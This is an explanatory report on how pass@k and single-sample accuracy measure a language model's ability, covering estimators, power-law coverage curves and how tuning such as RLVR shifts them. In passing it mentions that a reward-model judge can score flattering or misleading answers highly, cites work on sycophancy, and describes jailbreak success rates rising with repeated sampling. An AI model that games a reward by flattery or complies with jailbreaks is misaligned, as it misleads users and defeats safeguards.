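# Pass@k and single-sample accuracy as measures of a language model's ability, and why they diverge after preference tuning

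## What the two measures count, and how models are tuned

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. For problems with checkable answers, single-sample accuracy is the share of problems the model gets right with one answer per problem. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k answers is correct.

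The two scores can differ widely, even for the same model on the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its single-sample accuracy on that problem is 0.05. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Its pass@100, the chance that at least one of those attempts is right, is therefore about 0.994.

Researchers often treat the higher number as a sign of latent capability, meaning what a model could do with more samples, better prompts or further training, even if a single answer does not show it. This reading matters more because the two scores do not always rise and fall together. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes models that training has made better on the first attempt but that solve fewer distinct problems than their starting models when given hundreds of attempts. Whether such a model has gained or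 lost ability depends a good deal on what the two measures count.

### One answer, any answer and the chosen answer

Both measures are based on the per-problem success rate, p, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. It depends on both the model and the problem, and is defined for a fixed prompt, sampling settings and grading method. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that another system may succeed more or less often on the same task, so no problem is inherently "a 5% problem". An answer can also be long. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested models on real software issues from GitHub, one sample was a whole session in which the model moved through a code base and edited files.

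Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of a test set's problems that a model would solve, on average, if it sampled one answer to each. It equals the average of p over those problems, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

Many published scores are instead greedy accuracy, for which the model always takes its most probable next token and so (barring hardware quirks) gives the same answer every time. On any one problem the greedy score is either 0 or 1, while p can also be anything in between. If a model is right 60% of the time on some problem, its greedy answer will often be right too, and it then scores 1 on greedy accuracy but 0.6 on pass@1. In practice the two scores are usually close. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared them for several small models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, with six sampling runs each, and found greedy accuracy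 at most 2.8 points higher. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives 0.646 for greedy and 0.615 for sampled answers on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. But the gap can be large, so it is not safe to compare one model's greedy score with another's pass@1. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), the two scores agree within 1.7 points for one model, Qwen2.5-Math, and differ by 12 to 18 points for another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which falls into endless repetition under greedy decoding.

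For pass@k, suppose the k attempts are independent. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k of a test set is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over its problems. A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems solved by at least one sample within the budget, and for coding tasks they equate it with pass@k.

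People confuse pass@k with two other procedures that also draw many samples. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-n with a selector uses a scoring rule to pick one of n samples, and only that sample counts. Both produce a single answer, as a user would want, whereas pass@k gives credit if any sample is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best sample.

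If 60% of the model's answers to the earlier problem with a 5% success rate are the same wrong number, a vote over 100 samples will almost always return that number, even though pass@100 is 0.994. Drawing more samples makes the vote even more likely to be wrong.

The gap is just as clear in real data. Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write Python functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, out of 100, solved 44.5%, and the oracle's choice solved 77.5%. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the largest gain from voting or a learned scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on what any selector can achieve with the same k samples,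 and a selector can fall far short of it.

### Where pass@k came from, and how to estimate it

Pass@k developed in code generation, where a program is easy to check by running it against its tests. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system that turned pseudocode into C++ programs. The system's translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search tried combinations of lines until a program passed the public tests or the budget of trials ran out. The system solved about a quarter of the cases using only the top version of each line, and 44.7% with 100 trials.

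Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget of trials, and *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) followed up with the same idea on the same data. The measure differs slightly from today's pass@k because the search tried candidates from most to least probable, so the trials were not independent draws and the formula above does not describe them. The system also had to submit one final program, chosen using the public tests and then scored on hidden tests, which makes the measure closer to best-of-n with a selector.

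Chen and colleagues introduced independent sampling in their tests of Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 hand-written Python problems in HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100. Their paper also introduced the pass@k estimator that nearly everyone now uses.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is correct. This gives the right value on average, but it is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. (They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.) Now consider every possible way of choosing k answers out of the n. There are C(n, k) of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A choice contains no correct answer only if all k members come from the n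 − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) such choices. The share of choices that contain at least one correct answer is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Say a model gives 10 answers to a problem, 2 of them correct, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 answers from 10, and 56 ways to choose 5 from the 8 wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

On average over repeated experiments, this estimator equals the true value. Any 5 of the 10 answers are themselves 5 independent attempts, so the chance that they include a success is 1 − (1 − p)^5. The estimator is the fraction of all such sets that contain a success, so its expected value is the same. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically by summing over the possible values of c.

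Using the observed success rate, c/n, in place of p underestimates pass@5 on average. Here c/n is 0.2, so this method gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672, while the subset estimator gives 0.778. If p really is 0.2, then 0.672 is the right answer for this experiment. But the experimenter does not know p, and the number of correct answers varies from one experiment to the next. Pass@5 climbs steeply when p is small and flattens out as p grows, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky count raises it. If p is 0.2 and someone repeats the experiment many times, the estimates from c/n average about 0.594, while those from the subset estimator average the true value, 0.672.

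The shortcut gives too low a figure because it amounts to drawing 5 answers from the 10 with replacement. The same wrong answer can then be drawn twice, and the repeat adds no new chance of success. Chen and colleagues found that some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples can appear to have a better model.

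Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends using one batch of n samples to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, which takes less compute than a new run for each k. But reusing samples doesn't make up for a small n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires independent samples for the same prompt and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. In the example with 10 answers, the estimate of pass@9 is exactly 1 because any 9 of the 10 answers must include a correct one, but with p = 0.2 the true value is 0.866.

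If none of the n answers is correct, the pass@k estimate is 0 for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that p may still be above zero. For example, a model with a success rate of one in a thousand will fail all 200 attempts about 82% of the time.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Across a test set of many problems, a model's pass@k depends on both its average success rate and how much that rate varies from problem to problem.

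On a hypothetical test of ten problems, Model A has a success rate of 0.1 on every problem. Model B has a success rate of 0.8 on six problems and 0.001 on the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.601 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.603 |
| 9 | 0.613 | 0.604 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 0.606 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.625 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.853 |

With one attempt, Model B scores almost five times as high as Model A. With 64 attempts, Model A solves nearly every problem, while Model B still solves only a little over six in ten. The curves cross between k = 8 and k = 9, so tests at k = 4 and k = 16 would rank the models in opposite orders even if both were done correctly.

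By the fourth attempt, Model B has little left to gain from its six easy problems. Nearly all later gains in its pass@k come from the four hard ones, and they come very slowly because the model solves each hard problem only once in a thousand attempts on average. Model A has no easy problems, but none of its problems are nearly hopeless either.

A model that succeeds 48% of the time on each of the ten problems has the same pass@1 as Model B, but its pass@5 is about 0.96, compared with 0.60 for Model B. Milletarì and Kundu point out that one has to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula would wrongly give Model B a pass@5 of about 0.96.

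For a large test set one can write the same thing with a density f(p), which describes how the success rates are spread over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this integral to explain why the average over a whole test set often improves much more slowly than results on any single problem. On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows, while the average often follows a power law. They attribute the slow improvement to a small share of problems with extremely low success rates, which are almost the only ones left unsolved when k is large. They prove that the exponent of the power law depends on how densely problems are concentrated near p = 0, and they find such a concentration in the results of the Pythia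 models, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems.

Real success rates do vary this widely. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once, but has only about a 39% chance of solving the third. Pass@k at a single value of k doesn't show this variation, so Zhou reports it at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

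### Base models and the ways of tuning them

The two measures diverge mostly in comparisons of a model before and after further training. Before that training, it is a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It has learned a great deal from that text, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions. When given a question, it may answer it or continue with another question, as a page of exercises would.

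Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after that. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. This mainly teaches the model the form of a proper answer.

Preference tuning trains a model to favour answers that people, or another model acting as judge, like better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score any answer by how much people would probably like it. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Verma thinks this stage shapes taste well but correctness poorly, because the judge is itself a model and can give high scores to flattering or misleading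 answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes DPO data as triplets of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model's starting probabilities. The preferences need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that part of the DPO data for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, consists of 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer.

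In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge. It runs unit tests or compares the final number with the known solution, and returns 1 or 0. A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. RLVR is not strictly preference tuning, because it doesn't use anyone's preferences. This report covers it because much of the evidence on pass@k comes from models tuned this way.

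Reinforcement learning of either sort usually comes with a restraint called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the model it started from, and r for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log π(answer) − log π₀(answer) over answers that the model in training produces. An answer that the model now gives ten times as often as it did at the start adds log 10, about 2.3, to that average each time it comes up. The weight β sets the price. With a large β the model stays near its starting point, and with a small one it can move a long way in pursuit of reward. DPO has no separate penalty term, but a β inside its loss does the same job.

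Developers often apply several of these methods in a row. The openly documented Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families both went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Comparing such a model after tuning with its base model shows only the combined effect of all three stages. Determining which stage changed which score requires the checkpoints saved between stages.

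## The case that success in any of many samples reveals ability

The case for reading pass@k as ability is that many answers show more of what a model can produce, whereas one answer shows what it tends to produce. Similarly, a pianist who gets through a hard passage once in ten tries can play it, though she isn't ready to perform it. Verma calls pass@1 a measure of reliability and pass@k a measure of capability.

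For this to work, the rare success must be more than luck, which depends on how demanding the test is. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. An attempt counts only if it compiles without errors, leaves nothing unproved and contains the target statement word for word. It is hard to see how a model could stumble on such a proof. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has answers that are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) argues that repeated sampling is safe there for that reason. If an answer is a nine-digit number, 10,000 blind guesses have about a one in 90,000 chance of including it. (Tests with few possible answers are far more open to lucky guesses.)

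A rare success must also be useful. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the user can keep sampling until one passes, without changing the model. If not, further training may make the rare answer common. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, models tuned by reinforcement learning did much better on factual questions than their starting models with up to 64 samples, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples approached 256. The paper attributes this to training mostly making seldom-recalled facts easy to recall.

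### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The best-known evidence is from 2024 and uses models that are now old. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs in Lean, and a set of competitive programming problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. GPT-4o beat all three models on every task when each had one attempt, but with enough samples all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

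On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. Some of the steepest rises came from small models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the harder set of word problems. The Pythia figure is somewhat suspect because the grading checked only the final answer.

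Two other results make luck a less likely explanation for most of this. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered grade-school problems correctly, and judged over 90% of them sound. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. The second result is that all eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems, even with 10,000 samples each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

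Coverage often followed a simple curve:

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b,

where k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. With made-up values of a = −2 and b = −0.3, coverage would be 14% with one sample, 37% with ten, 61% with 100, 78% with 1,000 and 88% with 10,000. The fit was only approximate, and it was worst on the Lean proofs.

Repeated sampling still helps current models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks in a computer terminal, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Tmax-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, rose from 55.1% with one attempt to 84.0% with 32, above the 72.8% that the much stronger GLM-5.2 scored with one attempt. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt and 18 within three.

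In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time with one attempt, 79% with two and 87% with eight. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would have passed 90% of the time with two attempts and almost 100% with eight. Its success rate must therefore vary a lot from task to task, and such variation also explains the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted.

### Why coverage follows a power law

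At large k, nearly all unsolved problems have a per-sample success rate p close to zero, so the chance of failing all k samples, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−pk).

Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is roughly C·p^(α−1), where C and α are positive constants. A smaller α means more crowding near zero. Averaging e^(−pk) over the problems and substituting z = pk gives

share unsolved ≈ C·k^(−α) × ∫ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz, with z running from 0 to infinity.

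The integral is the gamma function Γ(α), which does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−α). When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) is almost the same as the unsolved share, so it also falls as k^(−α). This decline is the fitted law with b = −α.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the derivation in this general form. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law for the special case in which difficulty follows a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k arises only if the density of success rates has this shape near zero.

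The simplest case is a test whose problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. By contrast, a single problem with a success rate of 0.5 has a one in 512 chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts.

The theory also explains an exception to the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues examined data on jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. For one Llama 3 model, every request in the set succeeded within the sampling budget. Because there was no large group of near-impossible requests, the success rate rose faster than a power law.

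*DecompRL* (2026) interprets the fitted law as describing how difficult problems are. The law corresponds to a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. This distribution can arise when a problem has several separate requirements and the hardest one determines how hard the whole problem is.

The curve comes from retrying a mixed set of problems and doesn't require the model to get better at a problem with more attempts, so its smooth rise is not in itself evidence of hidden ability. Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that straight-line fits on logarithmic scales often predicted pass rates above 100%, while an existing method that fits the spread of success rates underestimated pass rates at large k. If p is exactly zero on some problems, coverage levels off below 100% regardless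 of the number of samples.

### Does pass@k forecast what training brings out?

If pass@k measures latent capability, it should help predict which problems models will later solve reliably. Epoch AI argues that if today's models can find the right ideas for a problem even once, tomorrow's are more likely to solve it every time. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* offers a small test of this. Before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems, other models had together solved 13 of them at least once across all their runs. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, but only 4 of the other 35. Part of the contrast must come from some problems being easier for every model, but the earlier rare successes were still a good predictor of which problems GPT-5.2 Pro would solve.

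Failure in many samples is a weaker guide to what later models will do. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the easier FrontierMath tiers 32 times in 2025. It solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% in at least one, and the last doubling of runs added only 1.5 points. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them. Pooling results from all the models it had run, Epoch AI estimated that they could solve less than 70% of the problems. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These results aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Still, later models can evidently exceed an earlier model's limit.

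There is a more direct reason to expect a link within a single model. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can reward only answers that the model samples. Suppose training draws a group of 16 answers for each prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about 15% of the groups will contain a correct answer to reinforce. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one group in 625 will.

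Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove a related result for best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of roughly N samples does nearly as well as a target distribution of good answers, provided that good answers are rarely at least N times less probable under the model than under the target. If they often are, best-of-n sampling can't come that close. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some such condition is thought to be necessary.

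The largest direct test is in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), which used over a million GPU hours. Developers usually choose the SFT checkpoint with the best single-sample accuracy for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues tested whether it would be better to choose by pass@64. They made many SFT versions of the same models, varying the amount of data and the number of passes over it in one experiment and the choice of examples in another. They then trained each version with GRPO and measured its final pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

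The table shows how well each score after SFT predicted pass@1 after reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 means the score put the checkpoints in exactly the right order. R² measures how well a line fitted to half the checkpoints predicted the results of the other half, with 1 being perfect.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Rank correlation, pass@1 | Rank correlation, pass@64 | R², pass@1 | R², pass@64 |
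|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and training | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Amount of data and training | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The comparisons mostly favor pass@64, but the evidence is limited despite the many GPU hours used. The first experiment had only 16 Llama checkpoints and ten Mistral checkpoints. For Mistral, pass@64 had an R² of 0.57, which varied widely with the checkpoints used for fitting, while the model's loss on held-out SFT examples did better, at 0.79. Kang and colleagues also left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations because its versions performed similarly after reinforcement learning regardless of their SFT.

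In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ran a smaller but more controlled experiment. The task was to apply a sequence of two operations to a five-digit string. One operation rotates the digits, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu prepared 18 checkpoints of three small models, varying how much each had practiced the separate operations and combinations of them, then gave every checkpoint the same reinforcement learning. All nine checkpoints that started with a pass@64 above zero improved. Of the nine that started at zero, eight stayed there, including two that could carry out each operation perfectly on its own.

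The ninth, a Gemma model, went from zero to a pass@1 of 0.476. Before training, it had solved none of the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. Among the nine checkpoints that started above zero, initial pass@64 predicted the order of final pass@1 almost perfectly, though initial pass@1 did nearly as well.

Other work from 2026 supports this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning too. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pass@k together with answer length to decide when to stop SFT. A later SFT checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the one they chose but collapsed during reinforcement learning.

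Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, report a case in which pass@64 clearly failed to predict performance after reinforcement learning. They gave a small coding model between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT over the same data. The five resulting checkpoints had nearly the same pass@64, between 0.897 and 0.932, but after identical reinforcement learning their best pass@10 ranged from 0.806 for the least-trained checkpoint to 0.481 for the most-trained one. Aphale and Liu attribute this spread to a loss of output diversity during SFT. A larger model from another family showed no such spread.

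This result is compatible with reading pass@k as a measure of ability, since a training run may fail to bring out an ability the model has. But it means that a high pass@k doesn't guarantee a good result from training. The evidence is stronger when pass@k is very low, because a model that never succeeds produces no successful samples for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Whether such training can also add abilities that the base model lacked is a separate dispute.

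### A feasible budget, a sound checker and a stated k

Brown and colleagues point out that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem. Saying that a model "can" solve a problem therefore means little without a budget that someone could afford. Some of their own budgets are affordable. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39. At DeepSeek's price per attempt, 250 attempts at one issue would cost $1.80. For forecasts about training, the relevant budget is the number of samples the training run will draw for its prompts.

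The checker matters more as k grows, because every extra sample is another chance for it to accept a wrong answer. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, a model that never solves a problem still has a 63% chance of appearing to solve it within 1,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. A checker can also lower the score by rejecting correct answers. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

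Finally, researchers have to report k with the claim. Verma advises using pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and never switching between them without saying so to improve a result. On the terminal tasks, Tmax-9B's 84.0% beats GLM-5.2's 72.8% only because the small model had 32 attempts and the large model had one. With 32 attempts each, Suvarna and colleagues found GLM-5.2 ahead by eight points.

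## The case that a rare success is not ability

Critics of pass@k doubt that one correct answer among hundreds is evidence of ability, though they seldom dispute the measurements. The model may have reached that answer by luck or bad reasoning, and the user may have no way to pick it out from the others. These doubts have not changed common practice much. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) still describes coverage, usually measured by pass@k, as the primary metric of a model's capacity to reason.

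### Lucky guesses

Brown and colleagues conceded that unlimited samples would let almost any model solve everything. On some tests, a fairly ordinary number of samples comes close to that. AIME, an American school mathematics contest that has become a standard test for language models, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers. A program that picked one of those 1,000 numbers at random would be right with probability 0.001 each time, so its pass@k would be 1 − 0.999^k, or 12% at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024.

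Random guessing needs fewer attempts to succeed when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* uses probability problems whose test set has only 30 different answers. Choosing among them at random would give a pass@100 of 97%. The untuned model in that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% by k = 8,192.

A model can also guess better than this, because some answers are more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that part of the growth in coverage comes from benchmarks whose answers cluster on a few common ones. To test this, they made a baseline that lists answers in order of how often they occur in the training set. They found that this baseline beat repeated sampling from some models on mathematical and factual questions. In another abstract of the same work, Honovich and Levy (2025) name MATH as a dataset where informed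 guessing matched or beat sampling with far fewer attempts.

Pythia-160M solved 57% of MATH word problems when given 10,000 samples per problem. A model needs to be right only about once in 12,000 samples to have a 57% chance of solving a problem in that many attempts. A model that had learned little more than which numbers are common answers could plausibly manage that. The Pythia models solved no programming problems, which fits this explanation because those problems require a working program, not just a final answer. It also fits Brown and colleagues' explanation that Pythia had seen too little code. The 105 solutions that Brown and colleagues checked by hand don't rule out guessing on MATH, because all of them came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems.

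The best reply to the guessing objection is to read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because their claim that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability depends on pass@k. For each model, they took the GSM8K problems it solved at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For the tuned model, 23 of 25 did.

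On AIME, the researchers first tried to remove problems that were easy to guess. They had a base model answer each problem many times without any reasoning, and dropped the problem if the model was occasionally right (for example, less than 5% of the time). This left 18 of the 30 problems. Among the hardest that the base model still solved, five out of six had at least one sound solution, excluding a seventh that was unclear. For the tuned model, the count was four out of six. On a set of visual mathematics problems, it was seven out of eight for both models.

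These checks make it hard to dismiss all rare successes as luck, though the AIME numbers are tiny. They count a problem as soon as one solution is sound, even if the other correct answers were flukes. That is the right standard for whether the model can produce a sound solution within the full budget. But the pass@k curve at smaller k also counts the flukes, so it may still be too high there.

Programs are harder to guess than numerical answers, and Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for code because a guess has almost no chance of passing every unit test. They saw much the same pattern in code as in mathematics. But incomplete tests can let a wrong program through, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that these false passes limit the accuracy that resampling can reach, no matter how many samples the model generates.

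Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, and f the probability that it is wrong but passes the tests anyway. If every correct program passes, the share of passing programs that are wrong is f/(p + f), regardless of how many samples are drawn. With f = 0.001, this share is about 0.3% for a problem that the model solves in 30% of attempts, and 50% for a problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

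A 0.1% success rate on an AIME problem is what random choice would produce, since the answer is one of 1,000 integers. A 5% rate is 50 times higher, so luck is a poor explanation for it unless the answer is a number the model guesses unusually often.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, suspect that guessing affected their comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the tuned model's lead shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 points at k = 128, which they attribute to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, it still led by 5 points at k = 128. Guessing probably explains only part of the difference between the two tests. Leads also shrink when both models have solved most of the problems they can, and on a 30-problem test 1.2 points is about a third of one problem.

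### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that most mathematics benchmarks compare only final answers, so they give these solutions full credit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that the base model Qwen2.5-32B produced with faulty working. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, moved the crossing point onto the hyperbola, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. For a problem about a tetrahedron, it set up a matrix with wrong entries, skipped the calculation and gave the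 correct answer, 104. Nothing in its working leads to 104, so the model may have remembered the published answer rather than guessed it or reasoned its way to it.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A sample counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of the n samples meet both conditions, the estimate for a problem is

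1 − C(n − D, k) / C(n, k),

which is the usual pass@k estimator with a stricter count. In the earlier example of 10 answers with 2 correct, pass@5 was 0.778. If only one of those two answers has sound reasoning behind it, CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-tuned version, as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. On the new measure, CoT-Pass@K, the tuned model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which took place too late for its problems to be in the base model's training data.

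The change was much smaller on the other three benchmarks. The base model could already solve most problems in Math-500 and AMC23 with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the tuned model showed no improvement.

Wen and colleagues also suggest why training that checks only answers might improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of a model's solutions are sound. The average reward is then 0.26. On average, sound solutions earn 0.64 more than that and unsound ones 0.16 less. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so it tends to reinforce the sound solutions. The argument applies to the training problems and assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can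 fail when a bad habit happens to produce the right answer.

The weak point is the model used as the judge. There were far too many solutions for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has a quarter as many parameters as the models it was judging. It checked each solution three times, and they reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three.

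If each check is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, requiring three passes accepts fewer than 1% of unsound solutions but rejects almost half of the sound ones. Requiring only one pass in three has the opposite effect. The two rules together would give a reasonable range if the errors were independent, but a model that misses an error once may well miss it again when it rereads the text.

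Bias is a bigger concern than random error. The judge's instructions were to flag missing steps and incomplete justification, so a terse but valid solution could fail. If the base model tends to write terser solutions than the tuned model, CoT-Pass@K would partly measure style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but mostly on difficult problems where the base model had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Those checks provide little evidence of how often the judge passed flawed solutions from the tuned model.

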